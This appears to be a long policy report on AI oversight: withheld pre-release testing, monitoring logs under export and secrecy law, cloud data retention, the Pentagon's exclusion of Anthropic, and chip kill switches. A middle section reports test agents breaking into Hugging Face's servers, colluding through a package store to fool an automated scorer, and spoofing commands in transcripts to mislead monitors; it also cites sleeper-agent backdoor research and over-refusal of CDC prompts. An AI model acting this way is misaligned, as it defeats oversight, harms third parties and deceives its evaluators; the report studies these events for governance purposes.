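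In April the institute had published an evaluation of an earlier preview of Mythos, the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and wrote that UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right, Mythos 5.1 went without some of the best testing available, which is a loss for American users too.

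Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from Britain is unconfirmed. The company declined to comment to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's report. Some British officials suspected the American administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic had said the week before that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access for partners at home and abroad. This suggests the government had some say in who received the model, but it does not show that it asked Anthropic to exclude Britain.

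The June order cannot have been the legal reason, because Lutnick had withdrawn it two months earlier. BIS could have sent another confidential letter, but the press accounts don't mention one. Even without a letter, the company may have chosen to check with Washington before sharing its next model abroad, because it had already lost its main product for 18 days. That would fit the dates, but so would a one-off decision made for ordinary commercial reasons.

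The British government did not criticise Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that UK AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. The government was more concerned in private, and the Financial Times had reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

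TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether this was an exception. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI might not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. That makes it less likely that the first refusal was an exception. It is unclear whether the institute has since received Mythos 5.1.

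In October, UK AISI was still able to publish its investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour during the July evaluations. ENISA was in a similar position in September, when it was testing Mythos 5 without access to Mythos 5.1. A tester with an older model can still discover kinds of failure that newer models may share, but it cannot tell customers whether the model now on sale has them.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects access to get worse. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testing institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues instead that an institute which depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

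The EU has moved in that direction. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that under the EU's AI Act the AI Office can require access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. A similar British law would stop a developer from refusing access. But it would not lift an American export control, so a company subject to both would have to break one country's law or keep the model out of Britain.

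## Who may read the monitoring logs?

Outside testers usually study a model for a few weeks. Once people are using it, the best evidence of how it behaves is the monitoring log. The developer, a cloud company or the customer may hold this log. Software usually scans all of it, and a few employees read the parts it flags. Export law can exclude some of those employees if the log contains export-controlled technical information, and secrecy law can exclude nearly everybody.

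A full log holds users' prompts and the model's outputs. If the model works as an agent, the log also holds its tool calls, the commands it sends to other software. It may include alerts from safety filters and reasoning text, the notes a model writes while it works out what to do. Prompts and outputs are the main evidence of misuse by people, while tool calls and reasoning text matter more when the model does something nobody asked for.

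### What the logs showed about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers read the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw reasoning.

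The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent exploits a given software flaw and retrieves a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat on them found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

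The reasoning text was the best evidence of motive, because Hugging Face's own server records could show a break-in but probably not why the agents wanted to get in. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no answers to steal. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

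The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained spoofed commands. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the spoof had worked. The researchers saw only small-scale spoofing but could not rule out better-hidden cases. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, which made it a useful check on the rest of the log.

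The researchers could not read all the records themselves, so they used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to have AI agents analyse them, though they described the agents as often unreliable. At 30 seconds each, the 70,000 messages would take one person almost 15 working weeks to read, not counting the transcripts. An agency with a similar log on a classified network would need a large team of cleared readers or an AI reader approved to run on that network.

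OpenAI also limited what the researchers could publish, without relying on secrecy law. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations of reasoning text, to protect its intellectual property. The private report had more than 100. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text. These were OpenAI's logs from its own test, but when the prompts come from customers, more people have a claim to decide who reads the logs.

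### How a log becomes controlled

The simplest way for controlled or secret information to enter a log is for a user to paste it into a prompt. If an engineer asks a model to check an unpublished process for making an item on an export-control list, the log contains controlled know-how. The model's answer may repeat it, and so may an alert that quotes the prompt. A paragraph from a secret report also remains secret when it is stored in a commercial chatbot's log.

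If the log is on a classified network, the 2009 classification order lets people read the classified parts only if they have a clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their work. Few of a developer's safety staff will meet all three conditions, which is one reason a developer cannot see how its model behaves on a Pentagon network.

The rule that lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items can also apply to a monitoring log. Suppose analysts in the same office ask, in one week, about the tides at a small port, the length of a nearby runway, the phase of the moon and the local word for "checkpoint". Each answer is in a reference book, but together the four questions suggest that an operation is planned and roughly where it will happen.

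Safety monitoring makes such a compilation more likely because it connects entries. A system that looks for an attacker who has spread a plan over several accounts will also connect the analysts' four questions. Its alert could then reveal more than anything the analysts typed.

Filters create a similar difficulty with export-controlled text. A prompt that contains real weapons know-how is more likely than most to trigger a filter, and companies tend to keep flagged prompts longer and show them to more people. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, for example, describes a policy of automatically deleting prompts after a set period unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them. The company could therefore keep a controlled prompt after deleting ordinary ones.

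For export-controlled entries, a company can mostly avoid trouble by storing the log in the United States and letting only US persons read it. Secret entries are harder to handle. When secret text reaches an unapproved system, which security officers call a "spill", they have to find and delete every copy, including those in backups, alerts and a reviewer's notes. But the entry may be the only evidence of what a user or an agent did. A sensible compromise would be to move one copy to an approved system for investigators, delete the others, and leave a note of the time, the account and the type of alert.

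### Does encryption take a log outside export law?

Encryption can keep stored data from counting as an export, but probably not data that a safety monitor has to read. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* excludes encrypted technology and software from the EAR's definition of an export. In December 2019, the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) created a similar exclusion for the ITAR, with similar main conditions. The current version is in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

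| Condition | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Encryption | End to end | End to end |
| Strength | A federal standard, FIPS 140-2, or equally effective means | The same standard, or strength comparable to at least 128-bit AES |
| Barred places | No intentional storage in an arms-embargoed country (Group D:5) | No intentional storage in a proscribed country, and no sending to or from one |
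| Recipient | No separate limit | The sender, a US person in the United States, or somebody authorised to have the data |

"End to end" here legally means that the data stays encrypted from the sender (or the edge of the sender's secure network) to the intended recipient (or the edge of the recipient's network), and that nobody gives a third party the means to decrypt it.

Encryption works well for a backup. An American manufacturer can store an encrypted archive on a server in Ireland and keep the key in the United States. The Irish technicians can copy the file, but their access does not count as an export if the data is properly encrypted.

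The encryption exclusion does not cover what happens inside an AI service that another company runs, because the model and the software that checks prompts for misuse both need plain text. If the company counts as the intended recipient, there is no third party, but the company has received the know-how and must be authorized to have it. If the customer is treated as both sender and recipient, which both sets of rules permit, the company is a third party that can decrypt the data, so the exclusion does not apply.

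Deleting the log immediately leaves less time for somebody else to read it, but it does not solve the problem, because the model still has to process the prompt.

### One prompt to Claude Fable 5

Losing the exclusion does not always mean that somebody needs a licence. Suppose an engineer at a company in Ohio uses Claude Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that offers models from several developers. She pastes in an unpublished process that the EAR control. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days so that software can check it for misuse, and AWS staff may read what the software flags.

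| Stage | Who or what handles the plain text | Likely result under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| She sends the prompt to a US server | Nobody while it is encrypted in transit | No export, because both companies are US persons |
| The model answers | AWS's servers | No export if they are in the United States |
| AWS stores the prompt | Misuse-detection software | No export if the storage is in the United States |
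| The software flags it | Possibly an AWS employee | A deemed export if the employee is a foreign person |

The third stage depends on whether the engineer's company has enabled cross-region inference, which lets AWS send requests to data centres elsewhere. She may never have seen this setting. If it is on, AWS stores the prompt in the region that handled it. If that region is abroad, the company has probably exported the process, because AWS can decrypt its copy of the prompt. That export may have needed a licence.

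At the last stage, the engineer cannot tell whether the prompt will reach a foreign person, because AWS's documentation does not list its reviewers' nationalities. It is also unclear whether the exporter would be her company, which chose to send the prompt, or AWS, which chose the reviewer. Her company could avoid both questions by using a model that AWS can run without storing anything. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example.

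When Fable 5 was released in June, AWS's terms required customers to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that the data left AWS's security boundary and that Bedrock had become a mere passthrough. Days earlier, AWS had described its misuse detection as fully automated, with no human review and no storage of prompts. By October, AWS was doing the Fable 5 reviews itself and sharing nothing with Anthropic, so one company held the plain text instead of two.

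### What do the cloud companies promise?

The commercial services keep more of their customers' text than the government services do, and monitor it more closely. The table compares the terms of AWS and Microsoft Azure.

| Service | What the company stores for misuse checks | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Software, and AWS staff if flagged |
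| Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Software |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Azure, commercial | Prompts and outputs selected for human review | Authorised Microsoft employees |
| AWS GovCloud | Nothing | Nobody |
| Azure Government | Nothing, as of July 2025 | The customer must do its own monitoring |

Microsoft gives the most detail about its human reviewers. They can see only text that the monitoring system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They use secured workstations to look up individual requests, and a manager must approve access each time. For models running in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

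That last promise concerns where the reviewers work, which matters under European privacy law. Their citizenship also matters under American export law. A French citizen who reviews logs in Virginia on a work visa is a foreign person. An American in Dublin is still a US person, but sending him the log would be an export. A company that handles controlled know-how would therefore need a promise about both the reviewers' location and their citizenship.

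Approved Azure customers can turn off storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft has warned that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review.

GovCloud, AWS's separate cloud for government and regulated work, comes closer to solving the export problem. AWS's *How to Achieve and Maintain ITAR Compliance in the Cloud* explains that only vetted US persons can hold GovCloud main accounts. AWS says it does not store or use the AI content that Bedrock processes there. Some data may still leave the GovCloud regions in normal operation, and AWS publishes a list of it. A customer has to check that list before entering controlled information.

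In Azure Government, Microsoft has enabled only some of its abuse monitoring and makes customers responsible for taking reasonable measures to detect misuse. Its content filters remain on by default. An agency might reasonably prefer the limited monitoring, since it keeps the agency's questions away from Microsoft's reviewers.

But the arrangement needs an agency that can do the monitoring. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (September 2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and a service for running agents were available in Azure Government. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests in July, although the main model in the attack was an internal one. There is no public evidence of a similar incident on a government cloud. If one began, however, a content filter might not detect agents leaving each other notes in a package store,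 so someone at the agency would have to be reading the tool calls.

### Thirty days or none?

Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts for 30 days when it released Fable 5. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a skilled attacker can divide a task among many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. The company also wants to detect the use of stolen customer logins, which is hard without a record of normal use. It says it does not train on business data without explicit permission.

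Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Some hold legally privileged documents, drug-safety reports or financial information that only certain staff may see. A bank that lets Anthropic store its prompts may also have to notify its own clients and change their contracts. The objections also concern security, because every extra copy gives thieves another place to steal the data. A log of agent activity may be especially valuable to them, since it can contain passwords and working attack methods.

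OpenAI used the disagreement to distinguish itself. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's rule with Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI was testing with early customers. OpenAI accepts Anthropic's main argument, that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which the customer stores the text, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys the customer controls. Software checks for patterns and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more.

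Anthropic then announced a similar plan, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, less than three months after releasing Fable 5. Customers will be able to keep the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's software will search the logs and alert the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them.

CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Anthropic's policy in late November was still to keep prompts for at least 30 days by default, including for the newer Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, which on Bedrock ends on 31 December 2026. The offer does not cover the Mythos models.

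It is unsettled whether either design would meet the encryption exclusion, because the software still has to read plain text and the export rules make no exception for a third party that decrypts data by machine. The answer may depend on where the software runs. If it runs entirely within the customer's own network, the customer can argue that nobody else had the means to decrypt the log. Anthropic's announcement says that cloud providers may charge customers for data leaving their storage, which suggests that some analysis could happen elsewhere. The question matters little if everything stays in the United States, where using software instead of human reviewers also removes the risk of a foreign reviewer.

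In the Hugging Face investigation, strict 30-day deletion would have erased nearly all the records of the attack before the researchers received the fullest set of transcripts. The agents' main message board started on 8 July, and the last meaningful attack was on 13 July. The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July but did not receive that set until their third visit, on 15 and 16 August. An exception for investigations, like Anthropic's, would have saved the records if somebody had noticed the problem in time, but not if the logs had never been retained.

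This case is only a partial guide to business logs, because OpenAI was studying its own test and had no customer's secrets to protect, but it suggests what a developer would lose by receiving only an alert's type and severity. "Cyberattack, severe" would have been accurate in July, but OpenAI would not have learned from it that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, that some of their tasks were impossible or that they were falsifying transcripts. Engineers would need to know all of this to correct the model or the test.

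Sending the full alert to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's login or an agent has started ignoring instructions, because the customer wants to stop both. It works less well when the customer is misusing the model. OpenAI's design still gives OpenAI a signal it can use to cut off access. Anthropic says its real-time filters and enforcement systems will still apply to all traffic. But those filters are least likely to catch an attacker who spreads the work over many ordinary-looking requests, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping logs.

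## Why do governments treat a kill switch as a security threat?

Governments mainly fear a kill switch that someone else controls. A developer that finds misuse in its logs can usually cut off the customer, which protects the public if the customer is a criminal. But if the customer is an army, a private company could use the same power to stop a military system during a war.

Each possible holder of a kill switch has a weakness. The operator can turn off its own servers, but it may not notice a fault or may not want to stop. The developer knows the model better and often hears about flaws from other customers, but it could use the switch to win a dispute over money or politics. A third party, such as a regulator, can overrule them both, as a launch range does when it destroys a stray rocket, but the operator then depends on someone who may lose nothing when the system stops.

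In March 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, partly because officials said the company could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The American government also made use of this kind of control in June, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models from every customer within hours. Anthropic could do this because it controlled access to the models.

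### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to its chief executive in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

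Anthropic's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, though the Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months.

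A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain purchases, including as a subcontractor. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that Congress had in mind companies such as the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei when it passed one of the two laws Hegseth used.

The government's technical case is in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors, and "drift", in which the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

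Michael's memo also accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operations. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its terms of use. Even so, I can see why a commander would dislike having to phone a supplier during an operation. If the company refused, the model would still work, but the commander would have to break a contract to carry on.

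There was also a disputed incident in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk, even if the supplier has no intention of sabotage. This is a reasonable concern about any essential supplier. A company can go bankrupt, be hacked or receive a government order that makes it withdraw a product, as Anthropic did in June.

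### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote in a sworn statement that the company "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" or to influence military operations, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). In April, the company told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for models deployed by the Pentagon, Axios reported.

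Anthropic's part in a Pentagon deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, it cannot access the model, see the prompts, or operate the filters or monitoring systems that run alongside the model.

The deployed model also does not learn from use or change by itself. Ramasamy says that to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one completely, whereas ordinary software can receive small updates. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. In March, the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic could theoretically update Claude in a way that endangered national security, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). If Ramasamy is right, the company could do this only by getting a new model through the Pentagon's tests.

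The government did not rebut this account. By August it had backed away from the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This supports Anthropic's account fairly strongly, because the Pentagon and its contractors run the systems and were well placed to find a remote connection if there was one. But the company's brief limits its claim to "existing arrangements", and a future contract could give it more access.

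Training is a more serious worry than remote control, because Anthropic decides how the model behaves before handing it over. A developer could in theory train a model to behave well in tests and badly when it sees a particular cue. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, showed that this can work by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

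The Pentagon's tests might therefore miss a deliberate trap in any developer's models, not just Anthropic's. Anthropic argues that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public. That seems right, so excluding Anthropic does little to protect the Pentagon from a real saboteur.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, each with its own route of appeal.

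| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the other designation, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Rules the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

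The law in the California case addresses the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the law covers covert acts, not a supplier's open refusal to accept contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair hearing.

The Pentagon had also skipped some of the law's safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself. Hegseth was supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he listed none. The day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here," which makes it hard to believe that he expected Amodei's company to sabotage a war.

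The other law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulation, and held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

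The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a clean break instead of checking each system that used Claude. It believed the exclusion resulted from the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" limited its meaning to subversive or deceptive acts, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked.

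The ruling matters for safety tools because it makes a developer's control over its product a possible ground for exclusion. The National Law Review article warns that a software supplier could count as a risk because it can push out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. On that reading, a real kill switch or a safety filter that the developer can change remotely would count at least as easily. The government must still find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the court accepted a "clean break" so readily that it may not apply that test strictly.

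Anthropic lost in Washington even though nobody had shown that it had a kill switch. Its lack of access was a reply to the claim that it could disable Claude remotely, but not to the objection about how it had trained the model. A developer can leave out a kill switch to reassure a military customer, but it still has to decide how its model will behave.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic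 out of its contracts.

The dispute also affected the NNSA, Anthropic's partner on Claude's nuclear safety filter. After the President's announcement, the agency issued "stop-work" orders to the company. It is unclear whether those orders covered the filter.

### What does an isolated network take away?

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks. This protects secrets and keeps out remote attackers, but it also removes most of the developer's safety controls. The table, based on the filings, compares an ordinary Claude service with Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems, which Anthropic cannot reach.

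| Safety function | Ordinary Claude service | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the model down | Anthropic can withdraw it | Only the government or its contractors can |
| Changing a safety filter | Anthropic can do it remotely | Anthropic cannot reach the filters |
| Detecting misuse | Filters can flag a request and sometimes stop it | A monitor scores the risk of prompts but cannot intervene |
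| Refusals learned in training | Present | Present, but adapted to government work |
| Terms of use | Anthropic can cut off a customer who breaks them | Anthropic cannot enforce them technically |

The monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and a high score doesn't stop the model from answering. The scores are useful only if someone in the government reads them and has the authority to act. Classification rules limit who may read the log.

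Remote shutdown may be the easiest function to replace, since the operator can turn off the servers. But the people who rely on a system are often reluctant to stop it, especially during an operation. An agency could give the switch to an office outside the chain of command for that operation, so no outside company would control it. That office would also need to see the logs to know when to use the switch.

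Filter updates are harder to replace. In June, Anthropic trained and released a new filter within weeks of learning about the jailbreak of Fable 5. If someone discovered the same kind of flaw in a model on an isolated network, the developer would have to tell the operator through an approved channel, and the operator would then have to bring in, test and install a new filter. Until then, anyone on the network who knew about the flaw could keep exploiting it. Fewer people can reach such a network, which reduces the danger, but an insider could still misuse the model.

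On an isolated network, the developer also can't quickly correct safeguards that block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode against the company, although the court found nothing to suggest that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. A similar fault on an isolated network could last longer, and the operator might switch the safeguards off.

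The operator can still test the exact model it will use, and the model won't change afterwards unless the operator replaces it. It can also limit which staff use the model, what they use it for, and which other systems the model can control. These measures work well against a careless user or an unreliable model. They do little if the operator itself wants to use the model for something the developer thinks is unsafe, which was the case Anthropic's two prohibitions addressed.

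### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. On 28 February 2026 it published some of the terms. The Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said that three technical and practical measures would help to prevent mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons:

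- The models would run only in the cloud, and not on devices such as drones.
- OpenAI would run its own safeguards, including filters that it could update.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would stay involved.

These terms give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had. A company that runs filters on a live service can see or block some uses as they happen, and its cleared staff can investigate a problem without waiting for the customer to describe it. OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. If the Pentagon had mainly objected to a supplier's control over a deployed model, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

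The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because the company had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes". If so, officials would have expected OpenAI to use its filters to support the agreed policy rather than impose its own. A government can see the same technical power as a safeguard or a threat, depending on whether the company that holds it agrees with the government.

In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He had an obvious interest in criticising a rival that had just won the business, and he apologised for the memo's tone the following week. But part of his criticism is technically plausible, because whether a use is permitted often depends on facts that aren't in the prompt. A filter can detect a request to write malware, but it may not be able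 to determine whether a list of names and locations will be used to find enemy soldiers or to monitor Americans.

Other critics focused on the wording, pointing out that a promise to follow the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons adds little if the government can change the law or its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed. Within days, the company also announced additional wording against the deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Outsiders cannot judge how strong these protections are, because OpenAI published only extracts of the contract and they cannot check what the filters block.

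### Location checks and kill switches in chips

The same argument about who holds the switch applies to AI chips, where China, as a customer, worries that the United States could hold it. American export rules restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers buy them through other countries. A chip whose location can be verified would make this smuggling easier to detect.

One method measures how long a message takes. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

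maximum distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Tokyo sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out Beijing, which is about 2,100 kilometres from Tokyo, but not every town in north-eastern China. A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is in a permitted area. Slow cables and busy networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate.

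The check can also fail if someone extracts the secret key and uses it to answer from a permitted place while the chip runs elsewhere. A chip on an air-gapped network can't reply at all, even if its owner is a legitimate customer with secrets to protect.

A chip could be designed to be disabled remotely. It could stop when it receives a signed command, or it could need a new digital licence every few months and stop working when the old one expires. The licence method needs no permanent connection, because the owner can load each new licence by hand. But whoever issues the licences can shut down a data centre by not renewing them.

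Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export, and exporters would have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with. It did not require a kill switch, though it asked officials to study further security mechanisms. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

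Other proposals made the boundary between locating a chip and disabling it less clear. Before Cotton introduced his bill, Bill Foster, a physicist and member of the House of Representatives, told Reuters that he wanted chips to verify their location and be unable to start without an export licence. A Chinese buyer reading about both ideas could reasonably think that location checks would lead to disabling.

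China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were already technically mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either. In August, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, according to Bloomberg. China also had commercial reasons to favour its own chipmakers, so security may not have been its only motive. Pakistan had the same suspicion about American help with its nuclear weapons. In both cases, the United States could have benefited from a hidden switch.

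Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against kill switches in general. He wrote that a built-in switch is a permanent weakness, because hackers and hostile states will look for a way to use it. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device that gave the government a way to read protected communications. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed.

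Reber also rejected the comparison with smartphones, which their owners can find or erase remotely. He argued that those features are optional software under the owner's control, unlike a switch built into the hardware. This is a strong objection to remote disabling, because if one key could stop every chip of a certain type, anyone who stole it could disable the chips in hospitals and power companies as well as those held by smugglers. Nvidia also has a financial reason to make the argument, since foreign customers are less likely to buy chips that Washington can turn off.

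The objection is weaker against location checks. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that controls built into chips need not involve secret monitoring or insecure backdoors. If a chip only signs replies to timing requests, the server cannot shut it down. Someone who steals the chip's key can lie about where the chip is, but cannot turn it off. The most direct harm is that a government or an attacker learns where a data centre is, which is usually less serious than losing the data centre, though perhaps not for an army.

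The distinction is harder to maintain once a chip is in use. Chips often accept signed updates to their firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, and an update could add functions the buyer never agreed to. The buyer would need to know that the location feature accepts no other commands and that later updates will not change this. An independent laboratory could inspect the design, but Nvidia would have to reveal valuable secrets to it, and a Chinese buyer might not trust a laboratory that the American government had approved.

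In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built software that can estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install the software, and Nvidia said it contains no kill switch. This meets Reber's condition that the owner should be in control. The software could help an honest cloud company notice that somebody has moved its chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

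## Has other safety equipment been caught by the same rules?

Yes. Twenty years before Congress considered tracking AI chips, whole airliners fell under American arms-export rules because a backup flight instrument contained a motion sensor that was also used in a missile. A few years later, those rules limited what American engineers could tell European colleagues about a robotic cargo ship that was about to dock with the International Space Station. Neither case is known to have hurt anyone. The documented effects are fines, years of legal uncertainty and extra work for the people responsible for safety.

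### One part in an airliner

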